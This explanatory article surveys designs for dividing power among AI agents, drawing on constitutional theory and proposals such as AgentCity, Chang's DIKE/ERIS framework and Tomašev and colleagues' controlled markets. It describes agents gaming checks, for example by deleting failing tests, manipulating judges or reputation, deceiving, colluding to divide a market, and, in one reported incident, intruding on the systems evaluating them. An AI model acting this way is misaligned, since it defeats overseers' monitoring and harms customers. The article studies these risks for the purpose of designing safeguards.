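# Checks and balances among AI agents: separation of powers, audit and appeal when agents game the checks

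## What are checks and balances among AI agents?

Checks and balances among AI agents are arrangements in which some AI systems examine, block, punish or reverse what other AI systems do. The phrase comes from constitutional government, where a legislature, an executive and the courts each hold some power to restrain the others. Organisations now use AI systems to write code, process documents and answer customers, and these systems produce work faster than people can read it. One response is to have other AI systems do part of the checking, and to divide tasks so that no system certifies its own work.

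An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and can act through tools, messages or payments. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how developers usually build one. A large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text, does the planning. Ordinary software around the model turns its output into actions and feeds the results back to it. The system repeats this loop and changes its approach as results arrive. An agent's principal is the person or organisation that it acts for and that is accountable for it.

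A check is any arrangement that lets one actor examine, block, punish or reverse what another does. Separation of powers is stricter because it gives rule-making, action and judgment to different actors, none of whom can take over another's function. A firm can have many checks but no separation of powers if, for example, one manager writes the rules, does the work and hears complaints about it.

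### A software-maintenance service

Suppose a small company maintains other companies' software. A worker agent looks for faults in a customer's program and proposes changes to the code. A reviewer, meaning an agent that approves or rejects an action before it takes effect, reads each proposal. An auditor, meaning an agent or person that examines actions afterwards, rechecks a sample of past changes more slowly. The worker can appeal a rejection, and the reviewer can appeal an audit finding. An appeal is a request that a different decision-maker reconsider a decision, and in this company a panel of agents that had no part in the case hears it. The human who owns the company is the principal.

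| Office | What it can do to the others | Who can restrain it |
|---|---|---|
| Worker agent | Proposes changes; appeals against a rejection | The reviewer blocks a change; the auditor reports a bad one |
| Reviewer agent | Blocks the worker's changes, but cannot write its own | The panel reverses a rejection; the auditor reports a careless approval |
| Auditor agent | Reopens past work and reports the worker or the reviewer to the owner, but cannot stop a change in advance | The panel sets aside a finding; the owner repeats an audit |
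| Appeals panel | Reverses a rejection or an audit finding, but only when someone brings a case | The owner overrules it |
| Owner | Writes the rules; appoints, replaces or switches off any agent | Customers and the law, from outside the service |

Companies have long divided duties among their staff in much this way, so that nobody both initiates and approves an important action. Reid and colleagues think organisations can extend that practice to agents without reinventing it. The owner, at the bottom of the table, can replace any agent because she runs all of them. But if she hires a reviewer from another firm, or a customer's agent starts sending in requests, she has only as much power over those agents as the rules agreed between the firms give her, and on the open internet there may be no such rules.

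The table also leaves out much informal power. The worker has the weakest formal position of the five, but it writes the description of each change and so shapes what the reviewer sees. The reviewer cannot directly observe whether a change leaves the customer's program in good order, so it relies on a proxy, which is a measurable quantity that a check uses in place of its actual purpose. One such proxy is whether the program's automated tests pass. Gaming a check means raising the proxy, or avoiding detection, without serving the check's purpose. For example, a worker games the review when it deletes a failing test, because the remaining tests all pass but the fault is still there.

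### Ambition, and the guardians' guards

Montesquieu gave the classic statement of the political idea in *Of the Laws Which Establish Political Liberty, with Regard to the Constitution*, the eleventh book of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). He wrote that experience shows anyone with power will carry it as far as it goes, and he concluded that "power should be a check to power". He distinguished making laws, executing them and judging cases, and based his argument on what goes wrong when two of these powers are combined. A ruler who both makes and executes the laws can make tyrannical ones in order to execute them tyrannically. A judge who also legislates has arbitrary control over the people before him, and a judge who also commands the executive's force can use it to oppress them.

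Montesquieu did not separate the powers completely. He gave the executive a share in legislation, but only the power of rejecting, which is the power to annul what someone else has resolved. He withheld the power of resolving, which is the right to order something on one's own authority. The legislature may not halt the executive, but it may examine afterwards how the executive has carried out the laws. The reviewer in the maintenance service holds a power of rejecting, and the auditor's work resembles the legislature's later examination.

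In *The Federalist 51*, written during the campaign to ratify the United States Constitution, Madison (1788) argued that powers separated on paper would stay separate only if each office-holder had both the means and a personal motive to resist encroachment by the others. As he put it, "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." He therefore wanted the members of each department to have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, and not to depend on the others for their pay. He expected the legislature to predominate in a republic, so he wanted it split into two houses with different modes of election. He also doubted that a veto alone would protect the executive, who might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones.

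The two conditions carry over easily to the maintenance service. The worker should not choose its reviewer, and the reviewer's standing should not depend on how much the worker likes its verdicts. The motive is harder to carry over. A senator's career and reputation are bound up with the senate, and the senator will defend its rights partly for that reason. A reviewer agent has no career, so any push towards finding faults has to come from its training, its instructions or some reward that the owner attaches to the job. Madison could take ambition for granted, but the owner has to decide how to supply a substitute and may get it wrong.

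Even with motives in place, someone has to check those who do the checking. The economist Leonid Hurwicz began his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), with the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it useless to set guards over wives because nobody could trust the guards. If every guard needs a guard, the series never ends, and the supply of guards runs out.

Hurwicz described the difficulty in terms of a "true game", which includes both the legal strategies defined by an institution's rules and the illegal ones players can also choose. Deleting a failing test is a move in the worker's true game whether or not the owner's rules mention it. Hurwicz argued that a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, can still need enforcement. Some economists had held that it needs none, but their argument counted only legal moves. In his account, enforcement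 succeeds when the outcomes of the true game make illegal strategies less attractive than legal ones.

He thought the endless series avoidable, and offered several ways out:

- Some obstacles need no human guard at all, such as a device that slashes the tyres of cars leaving a car park by the wrong exit.
- Voters can remove corrupt supervisors, which gives the supervisors a reason to discipline the guards below them.
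- Ambitious officials may expose corruption because it helps their careers. In one of his examples, members of an agency passed a share of their bribes up the chain until higher judicial officials set up a sting operation.
- A society may contain "intervenors", his own word for people whose ethics rule out corruption and who have enough power or standing to discourage it in others.
- Three guards can watch one another in a circle.

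The circle is the neatest of these and perhaps the weakest. Hurwicz made it conditional on watching producing truthful behaviour, which is in doubt. The maintenance service most closely resembles the case of the voters, because the owner can remove a bad auditor and has a reason to, provided she finds out about the problem.

### Rules for software agents

Computer scientists were working on institutions for software agents well before language models. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) traces this work to the "social laws" of the 1990s, which are constraints that a designer imposes on a group of programs to prevent coordination failures while leaving each program free to act within them. The study of normative multi-agent systems grew out of social laws. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) defines the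 field as the intersection of normative systems and multi-agent systems. It studies groups of software agents that are subject to explicit norms, such as obligations and prohibitions.

*Game specification in normative multiagent system* (Boella and van der Torre, 2004), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, puts Montesquieu's separation of powers into formal logic. It describes four kinds of agent by their powers. Legislators create and revise obligations, judges decide whether behaviour counts as a violation, policemen impose sanctions, and all other agents are citizens. This divides power more finely than Montesquieu did, since he left both the verdict and the punishment to the judiciary.

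A second line of work built running systems, known as electronic institutions. *AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) starts with a marketplace open to anyone's program. Different people write these programs, in different languages and for their own ends, so the designer cannot assume that they will obey the rules. The agents therefore communicate only through the institution's software, AMELI, which checks each message against the current stage of the proceedings and the sender's role, and passes it on only if the rules allow it. In a double auction, where buyers and sellers both submit prices, the rules can limit a buyer to accepting the lowest offer after a round closes. The software also keeps a list of each agent's obligations and removes each one when the agent meets it.

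This literature distinguishes between regimentation, which makes a forbidden act impossible; enforcement, which detects and punishes the act; and meta-governance, which revises the rules when they fail. AMELI's message filter is regimentation, rather like Hurwicz's car-park device. The filter works because a message in an auction has a fixed form, so software can recognise an illegal one. The maintenance service can use some regimentation too, for example by giving the worker no way to put a change into use without the reviewer's approval. But a filter that checks only form can't determine whether a forty-line change to a billing program is sound. For that, the owner has to rely on enforcement, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe detecting violations as a persistent bottleneck in open systems, where no monitor sees everything.

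### When the office-holders are machines

Madison and Montesquieu wrote about people, who have one body, one name and something to lose, but an agent can run in many places at once, and its operator can replace or rename it in a moment. Törnberg (2026) points out in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that this weakens reputation and makes sanctions harder to apply. Reid and colleagues note that dismissal does not deter agents. If the auditor catches a worker agent deleting tests and the owner retires it, the owner may well start a new copy from the same specification, with the same tendencies and a clean record. Törnberg proposes holding the identifiable people or organisations that operate the agents accountable, supported by records of what each agent did and which model it ran on.

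A company that could never pay a second engineer to reread every change may be able to afford a second agent that does. But the agent being checked works just as fast as the one checking it. A fault can spread through a system of agents before any human steps in, and a procedure that refers doubtful cases to a person soon has more cases than the person can read. Törnberg sees the same imbalance in scientific publishing, where agents can generate claims at scale without a matching increase in reliable scrutiny.

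Many agents may run on one underlying model, so the worker, the reviewer and all the members of the appeals panel may share its blind spots. Törnberg warns that agreement among such agents may provide little independent evidence that they are right. Montesquieu described a similar problem in Venice, which placed its legislative, executive and judicial powers in three separate bodies but filled all three from the same nobility. He judged the result to be "almost one and the same power". He did allow that the tribunals tempered one another somewhat, and the same may be true of copies of a model with different instructions, though experiments are needed to find out how much.

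The last difference is that agents are easier to audit than human officials. An official's reasons are mostly out of reach, whereas an operator can keep a complete log of an agent's messages and actions, and an auditor can read all of it. Törnberg runs MoltJournal, an experimental journal for research agents, with a public event log and a machine-readable rulebook. He also proposes running matched populations of agents under different rules and comparing the results, which the framers of a constitution could not do. But Reid and colleagues caution that the messages agents send one another can drift into forms that people cannot follow, and Törnberg adds that openness may help agents coordinate in ways nobody authorised.

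### A check is also a target

Any check that affects what happens to an agent gives the agent a reason to game it. If approval earns the worker its reward, a sound repair will earn it, but so will a persuasive description of a bad one, which may be easier to produce. This is a version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people aim at it. The evidence that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues collect includes cases in which models targeted the oversight mechanism instead of the objective it was protecting. Törnberg recounts that in July 2026 some 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face's systems to learn about the system that was evaluating them. Adding more reviewers or appeals panels does not remove the problem, because each needs its own proxy for good performance. If the owner scores reviewers on past performance, they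 may optimise the score; if she pays them per review, they may review superficially; and an appeals panel may repeat the bias of the decision it reconsiders. By Hurwicz's test, the number of checks matters less than whether the agent finds beating them less attractive than doing the work properly.

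## What designs have been proposed for dividing power among agents?

The owner of the maintenance service can divide duties among the agents however she likes, because she owns them all. Reid and colleagues call this singular governance and describe two harder cases. Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment with agreed rules that no single organisation can change. In open environments, agents meet over public infrastructure and no authority covers them all. With each successive case, the deploying organisation can set fewer of the controls itself.

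The published designs differ in which of these cases they suit and how much they leave to the agents. AgentCity, a constitution for agents on the open internet, has the most detailed mechanisms, and they show where such designs have problems.

### AgentCity and the "Logic Monopoly"

In a March 2026 working paper, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Anbang Ruan gave the name "Logic Monopoly" to an arrangement in which one agent plans its work, carries it out and evaluates the result. He proposed giving legislation, execution and adjudication to separate branches. Disputes would go to a "Judicial DAO" (a decentralised autonomous organisation, whose members make decisions through software on a blockchain). In April, Ruan and Xing Zhang built on this paper with AgentCity, which applies the diagnosis to a whole population of agents. When agents of many owners work together, no human can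 see the full chain from plan to evaluation, so the collective escapes scrutiny even if no single agent dominates it. In AgentCity, agents legislate, software executes and humans judge.

Both designers belong to the NetX Foundation, which is behind a blockchain project for agents with its own token. Their *AGNT2* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes further blockchain infrastructure, a network layer for the services that agents buy from one another. The foundation therefore stands to gain if people conclude that agents need a blockchain to govern them. NetX's *VII. The Agent Enterprise Economy* even claims that in its economy "the rational strategy for every participant is also the safe strategy".

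A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly, so that no single operator can quietly rewrite it. A smart contract is a program stored in such a record. It runs whenever its conditions hold, and it can control money, so it could for instance pay a worker as soon as two reviewers have approved a change. AgentCity has three tiers of contract:

- Foundational contracts fix who may take part and what the economy is for. Humans write them, and agents cannot alter them.
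- Meta-contracts fix the procedures of the three branches, such as how a vote runs. In the current version humans write these too, and agents cannot alter them.
- Operational contracts govern particular pieces of work. Each one lists the tasks, the abilities they require, the budget, the deadline and the quality threshold. Agents produce these.

The numerical settings are divided the same way. Agents set the operational parameters, and humans set the constitutional ones, which include the fees, the bonus for a good reputation and the rate at which old performance fades from an agent's reputation. The designers had a reason to keep the reputation formula away from the agents it rates. Ruan cites La Serenissima, a simulated economy in which 31.4% of agents developed deceptive behaviour during crises, and he blames the lack of any institution that could stop them from gaming reputation.

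#### How agents pass a rule

Suppose agents from a dozen companies need to repair a large billing program together. Each proposal for splitting up the job needs at least five agents as sponsors. A clerk agent publishes data on past performance, and the agents take a straw poll and then hold up to three rounds of discussion, speaking in random order. Each agent then ranks all the proposals. Every agent has one vote, whatever its reputation or wealth, and the result is valid if 60% of the agents take part. The votes are counted by Copeland's method, which compares the proposals two at a time and picks the one that wins the most comparisons.

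An automatic check then compares the winning proposal with the constitution. A clerk fills in a contract template, and a final check confirms that each parameter in the contract matches the proposal. If a piece of the job is still too large for one agent, the whole procedure repeats for that piece.

The agents vote on proposals in ordinary language, and a clerk turns the winning proposal into code using a set of templates that the agents cannot add to. The designers describe this as the agents writing the law, which overstates the agents' role.

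#### How the work gets done

Agents bid for the tasks in a contract. The software gives each bid a score:

score = 0.6 × (reputation × fit) + 0.4 × (1 − price ÷ budget)

Reputation and fit both run from 0 to 1, and a newcomer starts with a reputation of 0.5. For example, two agents whose abilities fit a task equally well, at 0.8, might bid on it when the budget is 100. An established agent with a reputation of 0.9 that asks for 80 scores about 0.51, while a newcomer that asks for 40 scores 0.48. The established agent wins despite asking for twice as much, so the scoring rewards past good work but also helps incumbents.

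The winner then goes through a fixed series of stages, starting with the software confirming the agent's identity, its owner and the version of its code. After doing the task, and before anyone evaluates the work, the agent must submit a Merkle root, a short code computed from its entire activity log. If the agent later altered the log, the code would no longer match. A monitor called the Guardian uses two separate scorers to compare the agent's behaviour with its usual pattern. A large deviation automatically freezes the agent and refers the case to the human judges. The next stage is verification, where the software compares codes if the task has a single correct output. For valuable tasks, several agents repeat the work and compare results. Contested outputs go to a human. A final filter blocks any output that breaks a fixed condition, and then the system records the outcome, updates the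 agent's reputation and queues the payment.

An automatic freeze can act as fast as the agents do, which no panel of people could. But the Guardian measures how unusual behaviour is, and harmful behaviour isn't always unusual. If a worker has deleted failing tests since its first day, its baseline includes deleting them, so the Guardian may rate it as less unusual than an honest worker that adopts a better method.

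#### How humans judge

Every agent, tool and sub-agent inherits a link to a responsible person or organisation from whoever created it. This ownership chain addresses the problem that dismissal does not deter an agent, because the penalty falls on the owner, who can lose a deposit, some reputation or the use of the agent. The designers state the condition under which cheating does not pay:

chance of detection × deposit × share forfeited > gain from cheating

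If an agent could gain $100 by cheating and would forfeit its whole deposit when caught, the deposit must exceed $200 to make cheating unprofitable on average at a 50% chance of detection, and $1,000 at a 10% chance. NetX's claim that safe behaviour is always rational requires the expected penalty to exceed the gain for every participant and every task, including tasks where the gain lies outside the market and nobody running the system can see it. AgentCity is more careful and concedes that an owner who accepts the loss can sustain malicious behaviour until someone detects it.

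A panel of at least five people, and preferably seven, hears the cases. It can freeze or unfreeze operations, order sanctions and amend the constitution. Members rotate, put down deposits of their own and may not have an interest in an agent involved. The panel receives the record of what happened from an audit system it does not operate, so it cannot shape the evidence. The other branches are limited too. The agents that do the work cannot revise their logs after committing to them, the legislators cannot change the formula that rates them, and the clerk that writes the contracts has no discretion over their logic.

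The deposits also protect the panel against bribery. Each member deposits the value of the mission divided by the number of members, and a briber needs two-thirds of the panel, rounded up. Buying four of five members would therefore cost at least 80% of the mission's value, and buying five of seven about 71%. The designers conclude that bribery would be irrational, but on these figures that is true only for a briber who expects to gain less than the bribes cost. A briber who could take the mission's entire value would still profit, unless the design's additional watchdog caught them.

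#### The clerks, and the search for voting blocs

Four clerk agents keep AgentCity running. A Registrar enrols participants, a Speaker runs the debates, a Regulator publishes the evidence and checks compliance, and a Codifier writes the contracts. A corrupt Speaker could suppress a proposal, and a corrupt Regulator could mislead all the voters at once. Yet AgentCity treats the clerks as trusted infrastructure. Its threat analysis excludes compromised clerks, and no agent is assigned to detect their misconduct. The paper leaves electing clerks and testing for clerk misconduct to future work.

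The system compares rankings to detect groups of voters who conspire. Agents that coordinate tend to submit similar rankings, so the software flags pairs that agree too closely and delays a proposal if a suspected bloc's votes could decide the outcome. The designers calculate that five agents with identical rankings would stand out even on a ballot of only five proposals, but innocent agents would stand out too. Five proposals can be ranked in only 120 ways, so if 200 agents each chose a ranking at random, about 166 pairs would match exactly by chance, compared with the ten pairs in a bloc of five. Longer ballots largely remove such coincidences, but they do not prevent the software from flagging honest agents that rank alike because they run on the same underlying model. The designers also accept that a small coalition, or one that coordinates only on the most important votes, may never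 be detected.

#### An experiment without results

Ruan and Zhang fixed 25 predictions in advance, each with a result that would refute it. The main experiment puts 200 agents, 15% of them with adversarial instructions, in a simulated economy with a shared pool of resources. It compares four arrangements: no rules, rules stated only in the agents' prompts, rules enforced by contracts, and the full system with money and judges. Fifteen more adversaries arrive, twenty of the best-regarded agents disappear, and a finished project fails its quality audit halfway through the 200 rounds. They predict that the full system will complete more than 80% of its milestones and the ungoverned economy fewer than 40%. If the ungoverned agents complete more than 60%, Ruan and Zhang will count that as evidence against the need for governance.

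The designers have reported no results. The April 2026 version describes the runs as in progress and the choice of language model as still open. They had completed only a pilot with five agents and mock contracts, which they say confirmed that the experiment was feasible. With ten repetitions of each arrangement, the experiment can detect only very large differences. A fixed decision rule in software will stand in for the human judges. It is more consistent than people are, so even a success would provide little evidence about the adjudication branch. The comparison between rules in a prompt and rules in code is the most informative part of the plan, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues have already run a version of it in a simulated Cournot market, where competing firms choose how much to produce.

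### Can code make a bad rule impossible?

AgentCity claims that its system makes unconstitutional legislation "impossible, not merely punishable." This applies regimentation, as in AMELI's message filter, to the making of rules. The constitutional check tests whether a contract stays within its budget, asks for abilities that some agent has, respects the separation of the branches, and arranges its tasks without contradictory dependencies. The claim holds for these four requirements if the software is correct. For example, a contract that spends 120 out of a budget of 100 never comes into force, so nobody has to detect the violation afterward.

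All four tests concern numbers, lists and connections. Suppose that the agents repairing the billing program vote for a contract that defines success as "all automated tests pass" and lets the worker edit those automated tests. The contract passes all four of the constitution's tests because it is within budget, capable agents are available, the branches stay separate and the tasks come in a workable order. But it also makes it legal for the worker to delete an automated test that fails. To prevent this, the constitution would have to forbid contracts that pay for worthless work, and a program cannot determine from a contract's parameters whether the work is worthless.

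The rule against monopoly has the same weakness. The software calculates how concentrated the work is from each agent's share of the tasks and refuses assignments that would push concentration past a limit. At the default setting, one agent can still take about 63% of the work in a market of fifteen or more agents. The software enforces the concentration limit exactly, but if it counts shares agent by agent, an owner who spreads the same work over ten agents will look less dominant. To catch that owner, the software must measure common control, which owners can hide by registering their agents under different names.

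In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose using smart contracts to release payments. Because these contracts cannot evaluate the meaning of a complex output, they add an AI judge for difficult tasks. The judge reads the work and the terms, then returns a pass or a fail for the contract to act on. The contract enforces this verdict even when the judge is wrong. An agent might also manipulate the judge with a carefully worded output, so they want judges to come from independent bodies and undergo strict performance assessments.

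AgentCity's safeguards depend on judgment in the same way. When comparing codes does not settle whether work is good, the system relies on other agents or on people. The designers acknowledge that if all the agents repeating a task run on one model, their errors may be almost perfectly correlated. The formal guarantees also rest on eight assumptions, including that the logs are complete, that the companies supplying the models are honest and that enough of the judges act in good faith. Enforcement by code greatly reduces the need for policing, since no agent can call a function outside its assigned role, but it does not make it easier to check whether the rules are good.

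### A language model under two critics

Power can also be divided into three branches around a single language model, as in *A Three-Branch Checks-and-Balances Framework* (Chang, 2025). The model is the executive because it generates the text. A component called DIKE, after the Greek goddess of justice, is the legislature, and one called ERIS, after the goddess of discord, is the judiciary.

DIKE places a text on a seven-level scale according to its emotions. In one example, the scale runs from despair to joy. An administrator decides which levels are acceptable, such as four to seven. When a text falls outside that range, DIKE proposes a rewrite that keeps the facts and changes the tone. ERIS then argues against DIKE, partly to prevent needless censorship. In one of Chang's examples, DIKE flags a remark about men greeting each other with kisses on both cheeks, ERIS points out that the writer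 is in France, and the text is allowed with a note on the custom. Deadlocks go to human moderators.

The constitutional labels fit loosely. DIKE both holds the rule and applies it, since it classifies the text and proposes the remedy, while the administrator chooses the limits. ERIS resembles opposing counsel more than a court. The debate also follows a schedule that moves it towards agreement. The prompts start both sides at a "contentiousness" of 90% and divide that figure by 1.2 after each round until it drops below 10%, which takes about a dozen rounds. Because both sides are told to become steadily more conciliatory, their eventual consensus is weak evidence that either was right.

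Chang's test covers only part of the design. He had planned to use hate speech, but GPT-4 and Gemini refused to process it, so he used love letters. On 24 test letters, DIKE classified the tone more accurately than GPT-4 did without special preparation, by 11.3 percentage points, or roughly three letters. The reference answers averaged ratings from five students, Gemini and GPT-4 itself, and DIKE had learned from letters that GPT-4 rewrote. *A Checks-and-Balances Framework for Context-Aware Ethical AI Alignment*, Chang's poster for the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML, describes a collection of 9,700 communications and states that 5% of cases went to humans. Neither document measures how often ERIS corrected a mistake by DIKE or how often it led DIKE to change a correct decision, so neither shows whether the judicial branch is worth having.

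### Markets, journals and common pools

Tomašev and colleagues consider the possibility that general intelligence will first appear in a network of specialised agents that trade skills, with no single agent able to do everything. They propose keeping such agents in a controlled market with four layers of defence: the design of the market, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. They argue that the layers together give strong protection if they mostly fail for different reasons.

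Much of this design resembles AgentCity. Each agent has a permanent identity tied to a legal owner, posts a deposit before risky work and leaves a log that nobody can alter. The market also has circuit breakers, as stock exchanges do. When transactions accelerate suddenly or one group of agents hoards resources, the software first raises their costs or limits their activity, and in extreme cases pauses all inessential activity. Tomašev and colleagues would withhold the details of the monitoring from every participant to prevent gaming, whereas AgentCity publishes its contracts where any agent can study the exact conditions it has to meet. Public rules let honest agents comply and outsiders examine the system, but they also show dishonest agents exactly which conditions to game.

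The proposal by Tomašev and colleagues addresses cost more seriously than the others do. Safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so buyers may prefer agents without them, and careful owners then lose business. Certificates that command a higher price could offset this, though Tomašev and colleagues admit that people can't always estimate the cost and risk of a complex task beforehand. They also expect a capable system to overwhelm or manipulate human approvers through volume. The paper reports no experiments.

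Törnberg offers seven principles in place of a finished constitution, and illustrates them with scientific publishing:

1. Those who benefit from a shared institution contribute to it. An operator earns credits by reviewing and spends them to submit papers.
2. Those with authority give reasons on the record, and others can contest their decisions before an independent body.
3. Functions with different standards stay apart. Whether a finding is sound is one decision, and how much attention it deserves is another.
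4. Reviewers come from different operators and, where possible, different families of models, and they record their opinions before they see anyone else's.
5. The institution rewards criticism and keeps its decisions open to correction.
6. Humans choose the goals and the acceptable risks, and agents choose the methods.
7. People test the rules, watch for unintended effects and revise them.

The third principle separates two judgments that one editor would normally make together, rather than dividing power among a legislature, an executive and a judiciary. The reason is that an editor who wants striking results has a motive to be lenient about the evidence for them. In the maintenance service, one agent could decide whether a repair works and another whether it is urgent. Törnberg's experimental journal, MoltJournal, applies the first five principles. He presents the whole list as hypotheses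 to test and has not yet published a comparison of outcomes.

His principles draw on Elinor Ostrom, the political economist who studied how communities manage shared resources without exhausting them. AgentCity's designers also measure their system against the eight conditions she identified in communities whose arrangements lasted. A group that meets them has clear boundaries, rules that suit local circumstances, and members who help make those rules. Someone monitors behaviour, penalties increase gradually, and members have a way to resolve disputes. Outside authorities respect the group's right to govern itself, and larger systems are built from layers of smaller ones.

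Jeremy Pitt and colleagues translated Ostrom's ideas for software long before language-model agents existed. They wrote her principles in a formal logic that tracks each agent's powers, permissions and duties after every event, and they tested the rules on simulated agents that draw on a common pool of resources. In this logic, an act such as announcing the result of a vote changes the rules only if the agent performing it holds the right office. The agents can vote on the rules for sharing the resource, a wider power than AgentCity gives its legislators. But they were simple programs whose behaviour the researchers had specified, so the work does not show how a language model would exploit a vaguely worded rule.

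| Design | Who makes the rules | Who acts | Who judges | Who can amend the checks | Where humans sit | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCity | Agents, for single jobs; humans, for everything above | Agents, within contract software | A human panel | Humans, including that panel | Constitution, panel and ownership of agents | Five-agent pilot; no results from the main experiment |
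| Chang | Administrators, through DIKE | One language model | DIKE and ERIS, by debate | Administrators | Setting limits and settling deadlocks | DIKE on 24 letters; no measure of ERIS's corrections |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Market designers and regulators | Agents in a controlled market | AI judges, automatic triggers and overseers | Market designers and regulators | Certified overseers and legal owners | None |
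| Törnberg | Humans, for goals and limits | Research agents | Agent reviewers and editors, with independent appeals | Humans, in the light of experiments | Goals, acceptable risks and accountable operators | A working journal; no comparison of outcomes |
| Reid and colleagues | One owner, a group of partners, or scattered bodies | Agents of one or many organisations | Depends on the case | The owner alone, the partners jointly, or no single actor | In the organisations that deploy agents | None; an analysis of existing research |
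| Pitt and colleagues | Members of the group | Members | Members who hold the relevant office | Members, by vote within set procedures | Outside, as designers | Simulations with simple agents |

### Who may amend a check

A check becomes less useful when agents learn to game it, so somebody must be able to change it. Agents with that power can also weaken the check, but leaving changes to humans alone limits how quickly they can be made. Ostrom's distinction between levels of rules, which Törnberg adopts, offers a way to divide the power. Operational rules govern everyday conduct, collective-choice rules govern how a group makes decisions, and constitutional rules determine who has authority. A system might let agents revise operational rules freely but never change constitutional ones.

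AgentCity lets agents decide how to divide a job, but not how votes work, how reputation fades or what the Guardian checks for. This protects the checks from the agents but leaves humans to do all the maintenance. The system's own budget suggests that this will be a lot of work. At the default settings, it takes in about $51,000 a month and pays out $98,700, and humans can close the gap only by changing the constitutional parameters. If they are slow to act, the system loses the reviewing and insurance that its fees pay for.

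The panel that judges cases and orders sanctions also holds the power to amend the constitution. Montesquieu's objection to a judge who also legislates applies here, because a panel that dislikes the result a rule produces can change the rule. The limits on individual members make this harder to abuse but do not separate the two powers. The designers state that if bad actors control the panel while most of the agents are adversarial, the architecture has no defence left. Separate bodies for judging cases and amending the constitution would remove one route to that outcome. Chang's framework concentrates power further, since an administrator can widen the acceptable range and so reduce what DIKE and ERIS can object to.

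Törnberg accepts that humans must have final authority over goals and limits, and adds that those humans should be accountable to the people their decisions affect. In the maintenance service, that would give customers a say when the owner relaxes a check to save money. AgentCity has no mechanism for giving people outside the system such a say, because its human principals are those who provide capital or agents.

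Two of the designs partly address the problem of speed. In AgentCity, the Guardian can freeze an agent instantly, but the panel decides whether to lift the freeze. Tomašev and colleagues let software halt a market, and activity resumes fully only after someone has classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. Both designs let machines tighten restrictions quickly but require a slower decision to loosen them. This is close to Montesquieu's power of rejecting, and it limits the damage a captured check can do by approving things, but it doesn't keep a check from stopping too much. An agent that learns to set off the alarm around a competitor can hold up honest work until a human has time to review it, and the wait will grow with the number of agents.

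Under federated governance, it may be unclear who makes even the slower decision. If the maintenance company shares a market with forty others and its auditor discovers a new way to cheat the common test, all forty may have to agree before anyone can replace the test, including those whose agents are profiting from the cheat. Reid and colleagues try to identify who can act on each risk, and for some risks they find no existing actor who can. In an open environment, a company can still refuse to deal with agents that fail its own checks, but it cannot change anyone else's checks.

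## Do agents behave differently when rules are enforced from outside?

Few of the designs for dividing power among agents have results to support them. Törnberg holds that the same population of agents can produce very different outcomes under different rules. In January 2026, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues published a smaller version of the comparison that AgentCity's designers plan. Agents running simulated firms divided a market between them much less often when an outside program fined them for it, while a written prohibition made little difference. But the experimenters measured success with much the same statistics that the program used to impose fines, so it is less clear that customers would have been better off.

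### Two firms and two goods

In the experiment's Cournot market, each of two firms decides every round how much of goods A and B to make, up to 100 units in total. The price of each good is 100 minus half the firms' combined supply of it. One firm can make A for 40 a unit and B for 50, and the other firm's costs are the reverse.

In the model, if each firm does the best it can given what the other is doing, it makes about 47 units of the good that is cheaper for it to make and about 27 of the other. Both goods sell for about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each firm instead makes 60 units of its cheaper good and none of the other, the price rises to 70 and each earns 1,800. The extra 356 comes from dividing the market, and customers pay for it. This is collusion, meaning coordination between actors who should act independently, at the expense of those they serve.

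A firm that broke the arrangement by putting 20 units of the other good on the market would earn 200 more that round and cost its rival 600. But the rival could retaliate in the next round, and both might end up back at 1,444. A firm that cares about the long run therefore has a reason to stay out of the other's market even if the two never exchange a message.

*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) showed that language models can divide a market between themselves without being told to. Two copies of a model played 50 rounds without knowing how many there would be. They could not message each other, but each kept notes for its own later use. In a sample run with GPT-4.1, each good ended up with a single seller, and consumer surplus, the value buyers receive beyond what they pay, was about 73% of its competitive level. A run still ended in collusion when the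 costs were nearly equal, at 49 and 50. Lin and colleagues write that agents never re-entered a market they had left, although one Claude agent considered doing so in notes reproduced in the appendix. Many of the six models tested divided the market, but only a few restricted output enough to hurt consumers.

### A prohibition and an institution

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran this market under three regimes. In the ungoverned regime, the prompt set no rules on competition and told each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit. The "constitutional" regime added a fixed notice to the prompt, but firms faced no consequences for ignoring it. The notice prohibited coordinating quantities, specialising in some products while ceding others, and holding back output to raise prices, and it warned that someone might monitor the firm's decisions.

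The institutional regime had a public rulebook, which the experimenters call a manifest, written in a form that software can execute. At its centre is a governance graph, a map of the standings a firm can have and the permitted moves between them. A detector called the Oracle looks for violations and a Controller applies the consequences. Neither involves a language model's judgment of the case. Each round runs as follows:

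1. A notice in each firm's prompt states its standing, its penalties, how to recover and how the other firm stands.
2. The agents choose their quantities.
3. The Oracle compares the market's public history with fixed thresholds. It has four signals: firms changing output together, firms staying too alike for several rounds, high concentration in a good, and a firm specialising in one good.
4. The Controller makes a move on the graph if the rulebook allows it, and records the move in a log that nobody can rewrite.
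5. The market clears, and the agents update their notes.

A first violation brings a warning with no fine. Further violations bring fines of 35%, 75% and then 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200. Persistent coordination can lead to suspension, which bars the firm from producing anything for a period such as five rounds. Warnings and suspensions expire. A fined firm can earn a credit after two consecutive rounds of recovery and use it to lower its fine by one level, but only if concentration has fallen below a set limit. Apart from suspension, the institution never changes the quantities an agent chooses.

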